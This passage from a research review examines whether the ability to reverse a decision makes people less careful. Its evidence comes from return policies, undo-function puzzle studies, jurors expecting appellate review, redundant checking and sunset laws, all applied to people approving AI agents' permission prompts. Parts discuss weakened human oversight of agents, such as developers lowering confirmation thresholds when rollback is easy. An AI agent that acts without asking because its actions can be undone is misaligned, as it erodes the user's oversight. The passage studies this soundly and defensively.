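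*UF Study* (University of Florida, 1998) describes the doctoral dissertation in which Wood began this work. She gave 120 marketing students different shopping scenarios and asked them to predict what they would do. In a further experiment, participants ordered real products from a catalogue, and the results supported the predictions. Under a lenient return policy, people were more likely to order, spent less time deciding, and tended to think of the order as a trial rather than a purchase.

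This is better evidence than ratings of imaginary business decisions, because some of the participants were placing real orders. The university's announcement doesn't include how much less time they spent, so the effect could be large or small. It also doesn't establish why they were quicker. Under the contingency model, an obvious explanation is that a bad purchase matters less when the shopper can return it, so avoiding one is worth less effort.

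But shoppers may also judge a product's quality by the return policy. A shop that takes everything back can't easily afford to sell poor goods, and Wood's participants expected better quality under a lenient policy. They may have decided quickly because they had fewer doubts about the product, and a friend's recommendation might have had the same effect. A note in a permission prompt saying that an action can be undone could have a similar effect. Users may take it as a sign that the agent was built carefully and become less careful about all of its requests, including those for actions it can't undo.

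Shoppers may also have decided quickly because more thought wouldn't have helped. They can't tell from a catalogue how a shirt feels or fits. Someone who can return the shirt may reasonably stop reading the description and wait to try it on. Without that option, she has to learn what she can from the photograph.

Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling published a meta-analysis of return-policy research in 2016. According to RetailWire, it covered 21 papers and found that lenient policies increased both purchases and returns, but returns by less. The researchers separated five kinds of leniency, which destinationCRM's *Return Policies Affect Consumer Behavior* lists as time, money, effort, scope and exchange. A shop can allow more days for a return, refund more of the price or make returning easier. RetailWire reports that leniency in scope, the range of items a shop will take back, also increased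 returns.

These distinctions matter because "reversible" can describe very different offers. A shop that gives customers a year to return something but makes them pay the postage is lenient about time but not money. People may respond to one part of an offer and hardly notice another, so an experiment that compares a generous policy with a strict one can't show which part changed their behaviour.

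A rise in purchases, like a rise in the approval rate, doesn't show that people examined the offers less. Some shoppers may have read the full description, still had doubts it couldn't settle, and ordered because they could return the item.

The common claim that people deliberate less over reversible choices has uneven support. There is fair evidence that people think these choices need less time and analysis, and some evidence, mainly from Wood, that they spend less time before ordering. It is much harder to tell from this work whether they make worse decisions as a result, because business scenarios and catalogue orders rarely have a correct answer that a careless person would miss.

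### Does the thinking happen later?

A shopper who orders quickly might be planning to decide whether to keep the item once it arrives, when she can judge it better. In that case, a researcher who timed only the order would wrongly conclude that she had been careless.

Wood found that shoppers with a lenient return policy were more committed to the product by the time it arrived and less likely to return it. If they had only postponed their thinking, they should have examined it more closely on arrival and sent it back if it disappointed them. Wood thinks that during the wait they forgot they had ordered it as a trial and began to feel that they already owned it. They also judged its quality to be higher once they had it, which she attributes to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. For example, someone who expects a good shirt may see thin fabric as breathable rather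 than flimsy.

On this account, the shopper thinks less before ordering because she can decide later, but when the shirt arrives she no longer treats keeping it as a decision, so some of the thinking never happens. Fewer returns don't prove this, since she may have inspected the shirt carefully and liked it. The university's announcement reports what people felt and did when the goods arrived, but not how long they spent inspecting them.

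The rise in returns in the meta-analysis doesn't settle the question either. Suppose 20 of every 100 visitors order under a strict policy and return 2 items, while 30 order under a lenient policy and return 3. Returns rise by half, but customers still send back 10% of what they order. The extra returns would come from extra orders and wouldn't show whether customers inspected their purchases more closely. Returning something also takes effort, so a customer may think hard about a disappointing shirt and still keep it.

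Wood's result is also hard to reconcile with Gilbert and Ebert's. Students who could exchange their poster became less attached to it than students who couldn't, whereas shoppers who could return their goods became more attached. The timing may explain part of the difference. Gilbert and Ebert mentioned the exchange only after the student had chosen, so it couldn't have made the poster seem better beforehand. A shop announces its policy before the customer orders, which might raise expectations enough to outweigh the unsettling effect of being able to change one's mind. *How decision reversibility affects motivation* links reversible decisions to a prevention focus. This gives more support to the idea of a second look, since someone guarding against losses might inspect a parcel closely.

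To find out whether people postpone their thinking or drop it, researchers would have to measure it both before and after the decision. They could tell half of the participants that they can reverse their decision, then record how long everyone spends and what they open, both before deciding and afterwards until the chance to reverse runs out. If the reversible group spends less time at first but makes it up later, people have postponed their thinking, whereas less time in total would mean they have dropped some of it. Researchers could also plant faults in the material to see whether the missing time matters, because people may find as many faults in less time if their second look is better informed.

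People are less likely to take a second look after approving a permission prompt than after ordering something online. A shopper sees what she bought when she opens the parcel. When an agent deletes a folder, the user gets no such reminder and may not think about the folder until she needs one of the reports, which could easily be after the 30 days are over.

The shopper also learns more by waiting, because she can try the shirt on. Whether an approver learns more depends on the action. If an agent has changed a program, running it may reveal a fault that the approver would have missed by reading the change. With the folder, she can see the list of files when the agent asks, and waiting only makes the list harder to find.

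## Does an undo function make software users less careful?

An undo function probably leads people to plan less before they act. However, most of the evidence comes from experiments that changed how much time or effort every action took, not just undoing one. Planning less also did not always lead to worse results.

Reversing a decision is usually much easier in software than in a shop. A shopper who regrets an order has to post it back, while someone who deletes the wrong paragraph can restore it with one keystroke. If being able to reverse a decision easily makes people careless, that carelessness should be visible in how they use software.

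### The case for undo

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recommended making actions easy to reverse, because people who know they can undo a mistake worry less and explore more. He also promoted direct manipulation, in which people click on or drag objects on the screen instead of typing commands. Golightly notes in *Harnessing the Interface for Domain Learning* (1996) that supporters of direct manipulation hoped it would reduce anxiety too. The web design blogger at Janko At Warp Speed (2010) thinks undo is valuable partly because it encourages people to explore and learn, which makes them more confident in their work.

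Other designers recommend undo because they think confirmation boxes don't work. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, says he has never seen anyone change their mind because of one. He complains that programs ask "are you sure?" so often that people click through without paying attention, even when the box warns them about something they don't want to do.

The interface designer Aza Raskin made a similar argument in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, a 2007 article in the web design magazine A List Apart. He blamed habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt they have seen many times. With a robust undo, he wrote, people can close their work "with reckless abandon" because they can always get it back.

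Raskin therefore expects undo to make people less careful, and he welcomes that change. His view is reasonable for the case he has in mind, in which someone closes a document without saving it. She loses only her own work, and a good undo function restores all of it. If she had already stopped reading the warning, removing it doesn't make her less careful. But the argument assumes that undo works, which is less certain when an AI agent sends messages or changes files that other people use. The argument also doesn't show how much less careful people become once they have undo.

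### Making it costly to undo

Psychologists have tested a more precise version of this idea. Someone solving a problem can work out the next steps in her head, or she can try something and see what happens. Planning takes mental effort, and acting takes time and effort. If each action takes more time or effort, she should plan more and act less.

O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, tested this prediction in three experiments. In one, people solved a slide-jump puzzle, in which pieces slide or jump into an empty space. O'Hara and Payne made moves harder to undo but no harder to make. When undoing was harder, people planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

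This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of undo, because people could make the same moves with the same effort and differed only in how easily they could take them back. However, it compared easy undo with hard undo, so it doesn't show what happens when people have no undo. Making fewer moves also wouldn't by itself show that people planned more, since someone who avoids an undo button that is hard to use may make fewer moves without thinking harder.

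People in the experiment could learn how easy undoing was by trying it. A user who reads a note saying that a folder can be restored for 30 days has usually never tried to restore one, so she has to rely on the note. She may respond less strongly than the puzzle solvers did, or she may overestimate how easy it is to restore the folder.

### Making every move costly

Most of the other experiments made every move take more time or effort. Several used the eight-puzzle, in which the player slides eight tiles around a three-by-three grid, using the one empty space, until they form a target pattern. The player can reverse any move by sliding the tile back, so mistakes are easy to correct when moves take little time or effort.

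In experiments that O'Hara and Payne published in 1998, some people moved a puzzle tile by pressing a function key, while others had to type a string of characters. *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* (Waldron, Patrick and colleagues, 2006) reports that the people who had to type waited longer between moves and needed fewer of them. What people said aloud while solving the puzzle also suggested that they planned more when moves took more effort. *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead* (Chambers, 2006) adds that the people who typed were finishing in less time by the end of testing, and that they still did well after switching to the function-key interface. O'Hara and Payne (1999) also found more planning and shorter solutions when the computer briefly locked the eight-puzzle after each move.

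Gilmore, in *Interface Design*, reports a replication in which, among people who clicked directly on the tiles, those whose computer took half a second to respond needed an average of 93 moves per puzzle, and those whose computer took 2.5 seconds needed 35. Trying a wrong move and taking it back meant waiting about one second with the fast computer and five with the slow one. This small difference was enough to change how people worked, even though they could lose only time. People with the slow computer still waited longer in total, roughly 88 seconds per puzzle compared with 47, so they may not have finished any sooner.

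Everyone in Gilmore's experiment then switched to the same interface for two new puzzles. One had tiles that slid along tracks with little room to pass each other, and the people who had used slow computers solved it in the fewest moves. They had apparently learned a way of working and kept it when the delay was shorter. If habits also carry over in the other direction, a user who gets used to approving actions she can undo might keep approving just as quickly when she can't. Gilmore's results don't test this, because every move in his puzzles remained easy to reverse.

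In 1991, Svendsen tested people on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move discs between pegs one at a time and can't put a larger disc on a smaller one. Chambers reports that people who typed commands needed fewer attempts to solve it perfectly twice in a row than people who used a mouse. Svendsen thought that typing and clicking had led to different kinds of learning. But O'Hara and Payne later had everyone use a keyboard and varied only the effort each move took, and people needed fewer moves when each one took more effort. The effort of moving may therefore be enough to explain Svendsen's result.

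It is less clear how far these findings extend beyond puzzles. O'Hara and Payne's third experiment in 1999 used a task more like office administration, and a delay after each action had the same effects. In 1989, Christina Haas found that writers planned less on a word processor than with pen and paper, especially before they started writing. But a word processor makes all kinds of changes easier, so undo may explain little of the difference. In 2017, Nikola Banovic and colleagues found that skilled typists on phones slowed down when mistakes had worse consequences, which is a simpler form of care than planning.

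Gilmore, however, made two versions of a tutorial on two-stroke engines, one with typed commands and one with direct manipulation, and found no difference in what people learned. This may be because working through a tutorial takes little planning, so the effort each action took could have little effect on how much people planned.

### Looking as well as planning

Planning several moves ahead is a different skill from checking a request. An approver usually judges one action at a time, which she didn't choose. Chambers points out that people who solve a puzzle in fewer moves may be choosing each move more carefully rather than looking further ahead. If so, the puzzle results would be more relevant to approvers.

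Waldron and colleagues measured something closer to checking. They asked 72 students to rearrange ten coloured blocks in a four-by-four grid to match a target pattern shown beside it. Some students moved a block by pressing an arrow key. Others had to type a command, which took about 2.5 seconds longer. The researchers also varied how easy the target was to see. It was always visible to some students. Others had to uncover it by pointing the mouse at it, and some of these then had to wait 2.5 seconds for it to appear.

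An eye-tracker recorded how often students looked at the target. Students pressed a button when they thought the patterns matched, so the researchers could also count how often they pressed it before the patterns actually did. The table shows averages per puzzle. Each student worked under one combination of the two conditions, and the figures for each condition average over the other.

| | Looks at the target | Moves | Times wrong about having finished |
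|---|---|---|---|
| Moving with an arrow key | 19 | 44.6 | 0.16 |
| Moving by typing a command | 29 | 35.8 | 0.09 |
| Target always visible | 49 | 38.0 | 0.06 |
| Target hidden until pointed at | 21 | 40.2 | 0.13 |
| Target hidden, with a further delay | 5 | 42.4 | 0.19 |

When moves took more effort, students looked at the target more often and spent about 60% longer looking at it than students who could move with a single key. They also took longer over each puzzle and were less likely to overlook a mismatch at the end. They were more careful by the measures of scrutiny used for approvers (time, information opened and faults found). The students who could move with a single key still noticed most of their mistakes before pressing the button.

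The effort of looking also mattered. When students had to uncover the target pattern to see it, they looked at it less than half as often and wrongly believed they had finished about twice as often. The list of files plays the same role when a user decides whether an agent may delete a folder. She may skip the list because she can undo the deletion, or because opening it takes an extra click.

With the further delay, students looked at the target only about five times per puzzle, and making moves more burdensome no longer led them to look more. Waldron and colleagues think looking had already reached its limit. If the same happens with permission prompts, an experiment on undo notes could find no effect on checking just because the file list is hard to open and few people read it with or without the note. Researchers would need to make the list easy to open before concluding that undo notes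 are harmless.

How often students wrongly thought they had finished is only an indirect measure of how carefully people approve requests. The students had made the mistakes themselves and knew exactly what the correct pattern looked like. An approver often has no such pattern to compare the request with.

### Risk compensation

Safety researchers use the term risk compensation for a related effect, in which people take more risk because a safeguard makes mistakes seem less serious. For example, seat belts and better brakes might lead people to drive less carefully. In the strongest version of the theory, people take so much extra risk that the safeguard has no overall benefit.

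In a 2000 review, James Hedlund described four conditions that make risk compensation more likely: people know the safeguard is there, it affects them (for instance, by making them feel safer), they have something to gain by taking more risk, and they are free to change how they behave.

A familiar undo button can easily meet all four conditions. The user sees it on the screen and feels safer because she has used it to fix mistakes before. She saves time by acting quickly, and nobody stops her. A backup that runs overnight without her knowledge can't make her less careful, even if it protects her just as well. An undo button may also have little effect on an employee who must follow a fixed checklist before every deletion.

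When a permission prompt mentions undo, the user learns of the safeguard and can save a few seconds by not opening the file list. Whether she feels safer depends on whether she believes the note.

The evidence for risk compensation is disputed even in road safety. A 2003 study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt use in the United States reduced deaths, with no significant sign that it made people drive more carelessly. This finding counts against the idea that people always offset a safeguard's benefit by taking more risks, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Driving also differs from clicking through prompts, because a driver who takes more risks may still be badly hurt, while someone who trusts an undo button may think she has nothing to lose.

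People can also take more risks with an undo function and still be better off. Suppose a user without one makes 10 serious mistakes a year, all of them permanent. If an undo function could fully reverse 95% of her mistakes, she would have to make 200 a year before 10 were permanent. If it could reverse only half, she would have to make 20. But if an action is wrongly labeled as reversible, every extra mistake does permanent harm. A loss of care that may hardly matter with a reliable undo function could therefore do serious damage when the label is false.

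### When developers rely on undo

Undo might also make the people who build AI agents less careful. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) worry that easy and reliable recovery will lead developers to put less effort into checking what the user wants.

An agent can't be certain that an action matches the user's intention, but it can estimate how likely this is and ask the user before going ahead if the estimate is below some threshold. A high threshold prevents more mistakes but produces more questions, and people who have to answer too many start approving without thinking. When the system can quietly reverse mistakes, a developer may be tempted to lower the threshold so that the agent asks less often.

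If the agent's estimates are accurate, lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% means that actions that barely meet it are wrong one time in five instead of one in 20. Bhatia and Neuman call this a moral hazard, which means taking more risk because others bear the consequences. The developer gets a product that interrupts people less, while others pay for the computing and bear the wider risks of constant rollbacks.

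In that case, a user could be as careful as before and still suffer more mistakes, because the agent would ask her about fewer of its actions. Her approval rate and her ability to recognise harmful requests might not change, so researchers would have to look at the actions the agent took without asking to detect the problem.

Bhatia and Neuman offer this as a hypothesis and say they haven't measured the effect in working systems. They recommend basing the threshold mainly on how reversible an action is, so they would accept a lower threshold for some actions, but they worry about a developer who sets it too low because someone else bears the consequences of the mistakes.

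They propose that every rollback should count against the reputation of the agent that caused it, even if the system fully restored the earlier state, but they don't want developers to make recovery harder. They compare this to aviation safety programmes, which record near misses. A record of rollbacks would also help to test their hypothesis, but a rise in rollbacks wouldn't be enough to confirm it. People may undo more things just because undoing has become easier.

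A single task can also combine steps an agent can undo with steps it can't. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an assistant pays a deposit to hold a rental flat, then deals with a letting agency's agent that demands too much personal data. A security monitor stops the task, and the user loses the deposit. The system could have cancelled a pending payment, but it can't get the deposit back. A developer who relaxed the checks because most steps were reversible would put that payment at risk.

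### Trial and error instead of planning

Planning less can lead to more mistakes, but it can also be sensible. Someone who doesn't know what a command does may learn more by trying it than by thinking about it. Shneiderman hoped easy reversal would encourage this kind of exploration, and several studies suggest that it can work as well as planning.

In Golightly's experiment, some people moved the tiles of an eight-puzzle by clicking on them and others by pressing buttons next to the puzzle. They then had to make a new pattern. People who had used the buttons took longer over a typical move but reached their best score in fewer moves. They paused before important moves and then made several quickly, which suggested planning. Those who had clicked on the tiles moved at a steadier pace, which Golightly interprets as trial and error. Yet the two groups completed the same proportion of the puzzle.

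Chambers describes similar results from Gilhooly and colleagues, who in 1999 compared two groups, with average ages of 21 and 67, on the Tower of London, a puzzle that also involves moving discs between pegs. The older group planned fewer moves ahead (4.2 compared with 6.0) and made more mistakes in their plans. They still needed about as many moves as the younger group on most of the later problems, although slightly more over the whole set. Gilhooly and colleagues think the older people made up for weaker plans by using what they saw on the board as they went along.

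Whether more planning helps depends on the problem. In a 2003 experiment by Davies, people who usually planned a lot solved the four-disc Tower of Hanoi faster than people who planned less, but they were slower with five discs. Planning a long solution in one's head may take too much effort, especially if moving the discs shows what to do next.

Forcing people to plan may not help either. In Chambers's own first experiment, people who had to enter three moves of the eight-puzzle at a time did no better than people who entered one, and may have done worse. When he instead used a scoreboard to reward people for planning further ahead, they needed fewer moves but took about as long overall. Delaying the computer's response also helped with a different puzzle, but less than the scoreboard did, apparently because people adapted to the delay.

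Longer delays can help with harder problems, up to a point. Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971), in *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, asked 20 people to solve a planning problem on an early interactive computer. The researchers locked 12 of them out for several minutes after each set of results. Those who waited five minutes did better work in less time than those with free access. An eight-minute wait was disruptive, particularly for experienced users. With so few people, the exact times are unreliable, but the results suggest that a pause can be too long as well as too short.

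These studies measured success in different ways, and the best interface depends on which measure matters. Someone trying out fonts in a document can reasonably make 93 moves if each one takes half a second and does no harm. For someone changing a company's customer database, one wrong move may matter more than all the time she saves, even if she can reverse the move an hour later.

Trial and error also requires people to notice when they have made a mistake. Someone who slides a puzzle tile sees the new arrangement at once and can tell whether the move helped. A user who deletes a folder gets no such feedback, so she won't know whether deleting it was a mistake unless she checks what was in it.

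## Are approvers less careful when someone else can correct them later?

Approvers often feel less responsible when they know that someone else can overturn their decision, but it is less clear whether they check less carefully. The better evidence of reduced care comes from people who check something that someone else has already checked.

Someone with an undo button corrects her own mistakes, so she has to notice them and she sees what she fixed. When a manager, an administrator or a court can overturn a decision, the approver shares responsibility for the result and may never hear about the correction. If a user lets an agent delete a folder of old reports and a colleague in IT restores it, the user may go on thinking that deleting it was fine.

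### A jury that expected a review

Lawyers have argued about this problem since 1985, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Caldwell v. Mississippi*. A jury had to decide whether to sentence a man to death for shooting and killing a shopkeeper during a robbery. According to Justice Marshall's opinion for the court, the prosecutor urged jurors not to see themselves as deciding whether the man would die, because the state's supreme court would review a death sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the sentence.

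Marshall gave several reasons why a death sentence is less reliable when jurors are promised that an appeal court will review it. An appeal court works from a written record and is badly placed to judge whether a particular person deserves to die. If the jury leaves that question to the appeal court, probably nobody decides it properly. Jurors who aren't convinced that death is the right sentence might still vote for it to express their disgust at the crime, trusting the court to correct them. In a divided jury, those in favour of death could cite the review to persuade the others.

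He also pointed out that the appeal court would review only a death sentence. Jurors who wanted to pass the decision on could do so only by choosing death. Many approvers are in a similar position. If an administrator reviews the actions an agent carried out but never the ones a user blocked, an unsure user can get a second opinion only by approving.

The promised review was also narrower than it sounded. The jurors heard that someone would correct a mistake, but Justice O'Connor, whose vote completed the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court case, explained that Mississippi's court presumed the jury's verdict to be correct. The state court would overturn a death sentence only if the evidence was overwhelmingly against it or there was too little evidence of the aggravating circumstances that the law required.

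O'Connor faulted the prosecutor for misleading the jury. She did not object to telling jurors accurately how their decision fits into the sentencing process. She later accepted, in *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994), that accurate information might also make jurors feel less responsible, but added that "we can never know for sure".

### What jurors remember

Much of the evidence on this question comes from the Capital Jury Project, a large American study of death-penalty trials. *Jury Responsibility in Capital Sentencing* (Eisenberg, Garvey and Wells, 1996) mainly examines whether jurors accept responsibility for the sentence. *An Overview of Significant Findings from the Capital Jury Project* (Blume, 2008) summarises their results for defence lawyers. About 70% of jurors believed that fewer than half of the people sentenced to death would ever be executed, and most thought that "very few" would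 be. A "substantial" minority did not accept responsibility for the sentence they had imposed.

Eisenberg and colleagues also found a "modest" correlation between jurors holding the judge, rather than themselves, responsible for the sentence and voting for death. This fits Marshall's concern, but the jurors were interviewed after the trials, so voting for death could have led them to hold the judge responsible. A juror who has voted for someone's death has a strong reason to believe that the decision was the judge's.

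In some states, a judge could override the jury's choice of sentence. Blume reports that Bowers and colleagues (2006) found jurors in those states more likely than jurors elsewhere to deny responsibility, misunderstand the instructions and rush to judgement. Monitor on Psychology (2011), the magazine of the American Psychological Association, adds that some jurors in the override states felt relieved that someone else would make the final decision.

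Rushing is a more direct sign of reduced scrutiny than feeling less responsible is. But the states also differed in their laws, courts and instructions, so the possibility of an override may not explain all of the difference. Across the project, 48.3% of 916 jurors, from 257 trials in 11 states, said they had decided on the punishment before the sentencing phase began. Many jurors evidently have reasons to decide early other than the possibility of an override.

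The project's percentages may not match those for all death-penalty jurors in the country because of how its trials were chosen. Devine, Clayton and colleagues explain that researchers aimed for equal numbers of trials ending in death and in life sentences, and interviewed four randomly chosen jurors from each trial. Foglia (2023), an investigator on the project, says that the researchers selected the trials deliberately. This makes it easier to compare the two outcomes.

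Studying a change within one state avoids some of the problems of comparing states. Hans, Blume and colleagues, in *The Death Penalty*, analysed sentencing hearings in Delaware from 1977 to 2007. During that period, the state moved the final decision from the jury to the judge. Death sentences became more likely after the change, but this may be because judges were harsher than juries. The total number of death sentences can't show whether jurors became less careful once their vote was only advice.

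### "Only a recommendation"

*Where's the Buck?* (Hoffmann, 1995) reports interviews with jurors in Indiana, where judges told jurors that their verdict was a recommendation the judge could accept or reject. Most jurors had found it very hard to take responsibility for someone's life, and the instruction that their verdict was a recommendation was one of those they remembered best. One juror said the judge had told them not to let the decision weigh too heavily on their consciences.

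Most juries also had a few members who wanted more time to think. The others often told them that the verdict was only a recommendation, and Hoffmann found this a highly effective way to persuade them. In one jury, an older woman was uncomfortable with ordering someone's death. The others reminded her that they were only giving advice. After more discussion they voted again, and she agreed.

Another juror said the word "recommendation" had relieved some of her guilt, even though she knew that judges usually follow the jury. So people can feel less responsible for a decision even when they don't expect anyone to correct it. An approver may relax because someone else formally has the last word, even if that person rarely uses it.

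People don't always hurry when someone else can make a decision after them. One Indiana jury deliberated for eleven hours, although a quick vote had shown that nobody wanted a death sentence. The jurors couldn't agree on whether the killings were intentional, and they feared that the judge might impose death if they made no recommendation. They eventually compromised, finding that one killing was intentional and that the prosecution hadn't proved intent in the other. The judge's power gave them a reason to keep talking, though they were partly trying to control his decision, not just to establish what had happened.

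In another case, one juror would agree to a guilty verdict only if she didn't have to take part in sentencing the defendant to death. The jury convicted him and recommended a life sentence, but the judge sentenced him to death. Another juror said he had hoped the judge would do so. Both jurors could accept the verdict because she had avoided responsibility for the death sentence and he could leave it to the judge.

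Hoffmann doesn't count how many jurors reacted in each way, and the quotations depend on their memories. He also says that the interviews don't show how feeling less responsible affects the sentence. The interviews support Marshall's prediction that jurors would point to later review to persuade reluctant colleagues, but his prediction that review makes verdicts less reliable is harder to test.

In *The Capital Jury Project*, Sherman draws on findings from social psychology that people who feel personally responsible for an outcome tend to take longer and rely less on simple rules. He therefore expects jurors who count on an appeal to choose death more readily. If so, adding more appeals to protect defendants would lead to more death sentences. But he has no new data on jurors, and he points out that no objective standard exists for the right number of death sentences. Making jurors feel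 more responsible might change that number without improving their decisions.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by giving mock jurors the same case and telling only some of them about a later review. The researchers would also have to plant errors in the evidence, because a higher rate of death sentences might mean only that jurors needed less persuading.

### A reviewer can also make people more careful

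In Beach and Mitchell's model, people put more effort into decisions that are irreversible and into those they will have to justify. In this model, a later reviewer can reduce an approver's effort by making the decision easier to reverse, but can also increase it by making the approver more accountable.

A second reviewer needn't make the first one careless, since accountability counted for more than irreversibility in Huffman's ratings of abstract decisions. For example, a user who approves deleting a folder has less reason to read the list of files if an administrator can restore it, but he has a new reason to read the list if she will also ask him why he approved the deletion.

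Research on social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task with others than alone, supports the same conclusion. A meta-analysis by Karau and Williams (1993) found more loafing when nobody could evaluate each person's contribution, when the task seemed unimportant, and when a colleague was doing well or doing the same work. An approver whose name appears beside every decision should therefore loaf less than one whose approvals go into a shared queue without a name.

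### Checking before or after someone else

Believing that someone will check later is different from believing that someone has already checked. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a colleague catches 80% of the harmful ones. If he checks before the approver and blocks no harmless requests, she receives 960 requests, 10 of them harmful. If he checks after her and can fully undo the damage from those he catches, she receives all 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, but only one in five of the harmful requests she approves does lasting harm.

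In both cases, only 10 harmful requests would do lasting damage if she approved everything, so her own check is worth about the same. Someone who weighed only effort against harm would relax about equally in each case. But when her colleague has checked first, only about one in 96 of the requests she sees is harmful, and she may stop expecting to find any. When he checks afterwards, about one in 20 is harmful, so she keeps seeing faults and can learn from the ones he sends back.

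Researchers have mostly studied loafing by people who check after a colleague or alongside one. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) reported that people monitoring an automated system checked it less when a partner was supposedly monitoring it too than when they worked alone. Cymek, in *Redundant automation monitoring* (2018), found loafing even in teams of two. Loafing can cancel most of the benefit of adding a second person. If one careful person misses 10% of faults, two equally careful people working independently would both miss only 1%. If each relaxes and misses 30%, both would miss 9%, hardly better than one careful person.

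Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. People who checked second saw that the first person made almost no mistakes. Over time, they checked less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

### Looking without noticing

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether the same thing happens when the first checker is a robot. They asked 42 students to inspect 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. Some students worked alone. Others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected first, with the faults marked in red. The robot's inspection was simulated, and the researchers had added the marks themselves.

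The pictures were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse. This let the researchers measure how much of each board students uncovered and how long they spent on it. In the first three of four blocks, the marks showed every fault, but in the last block, five faults had no mark.

Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five faults, compared with 4.23 for students who worked alone. But in the first three blocks, the two groups had spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area. They also gave similar answers when asked how hard they had tried and how responsible they felt. The researchers suggest that students with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If that is right, a log of time spent or information opened might not show a loss of care.

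The evidence on missed faults is fairly weak. The reported p-value is .029, but the test statistic (Z = −1.83) would give about .07 in a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. The researchers had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test may be reasonable, but whether the result is statistically significant depends on that choice.

The groups also differed in more than their beliefs. By the last block, students working alone had found many faults themselves, while students with the robot had seen 72 faults marked for them. The students with the robot had less practice at finding unmarked faults, and the red marks may have drawn their eyes away from the rest of the board. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers could show everyone the same unmarked boards and tell only some people that a robot had already checked them.

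In a 2020 experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls of particular colours. People filled about as many bags and made about as many mistakes whether they worked alone or with a partner, but those working with a robot tended to say they had tried less hard. Filling a bag differs from checking someone else's work because each person can immediately see what remains to be done.

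### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. Either nurse could be less careful, the first because a colleague will check later and the second because a colleague has already checked.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses completed a double check for most of these, but only 36 checks were independent, meaning the second nurse worked without hearing the first nurse's answer. In 3,296 cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. A nurse who is told the dose may confirm it without working it out.

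Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors when the rules required a double check. When the check was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors. Nurses who ask for an optional check may be more careful anyway, or may ask when they already suspect a problem. The effect of required checks is also hard to judge, because nurses skipped or failed to complete only 231 of them, probably in unusual circumstances.

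Douglass and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by randomly assigning nurses to check alone or in pairs during a simulated emergency. About a third of the pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with about a tenth of the nurses working alone. All the pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with about half of those working alone. A second person can therefore help a great deal even if each nurse is less careful in a pair than she would be alone, which neither study measured.

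### Laws with an expiry date

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Lawmakers who have doubts about a bill may accept it more easily, and may read it less closely, because a later vote can end it.

The USA PATRIOT Act looks like an example of legislators taking less care because others could correct the law later. Congress passed it within weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, with a Senate vote of 98 to 1. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. Parliament renewed or replaced it until a permanent law took over in 2000.

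These laws show that "temporary" measures can last for decades, but not that the expiry date made lawmakers careless. After a bombing, lawmakers are under pressure to act fast, and they may add an expiry date because they know they haven't had time to examine the bill. Urgency would then explain both the short debate and the expiry date. Some members of Congress scrutinized the new powers in the PATRIOT Act and pressed for expiry dates because they distrusted them.

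Famous examples are also a poor guide to how often lawmakers renew temporary laws, because people remember emergency powers that outlived the emergency more readily than laws that expired quietly. Some well-known laws did lapse, including the American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 and let expire in 2004. Calculating a fair renewal rate would require a full list of temporary laws, including those that lawmakers let lapse because the laws had served their purpose.

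Even a high renewal rate wouldn't show that the first vote was careless, because lawmakers may renew a law that worked, or one that has become hard to end once officials and businesses depend on it. Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws can be a good response to a newly recognised risk, since lawmakers decide again once they know more. This helps only if they examine the law properly the second time. To measure how a sunset clause affects the care taken in the first vote, researchers would have to compare the number of hearings, hours of debate and amendments for equally urgent bills with and without one.

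### Effort and responsibility compared

| Case | When the other check comes | Less effort? | Less felt responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checking chemical products second | Earlier | Yes, they checked less often and missed more | Unclear |
| Students inspecting circuit boards after a robot | Earlier | Not in time or area, but they probably missed more | No |
| People filling gift bags with a partner | At the same time | Not in output, though they tended to report less with a robot | Unclear |
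| Jurors whose verdict a judge could override | Later | Possibly, since they were more likely to rush | Yes, by their own account |
| Nurses double-checking medicines | Earlier for one nurse, later for the other | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lawmakers voting on temporary laws | Later | Unclear, because urgency could explain short debates | Unclear |

The chemical-product experiment shows most clearly that people put in less effort. Most of the juror interviews show only that jurors felt less responsible, and the evidence on medicines and temporary laws doesn't establish either effect. The user who expects the IT department to restore her folder is closest to the jurors, because the other check comes after hers. She will probably feel less responsible for the deletion, but it is much less certain that she will skip reading the list of files.

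## Do people who approve AI actions check reversible ones less closely?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by asking people to approve the same AI action and telling only some of them that they could undo it. The nearest evidence suggests that people approve an action more readily when they think a mistake would do little lasting damage. It is much less certain that they also check the action less closely.

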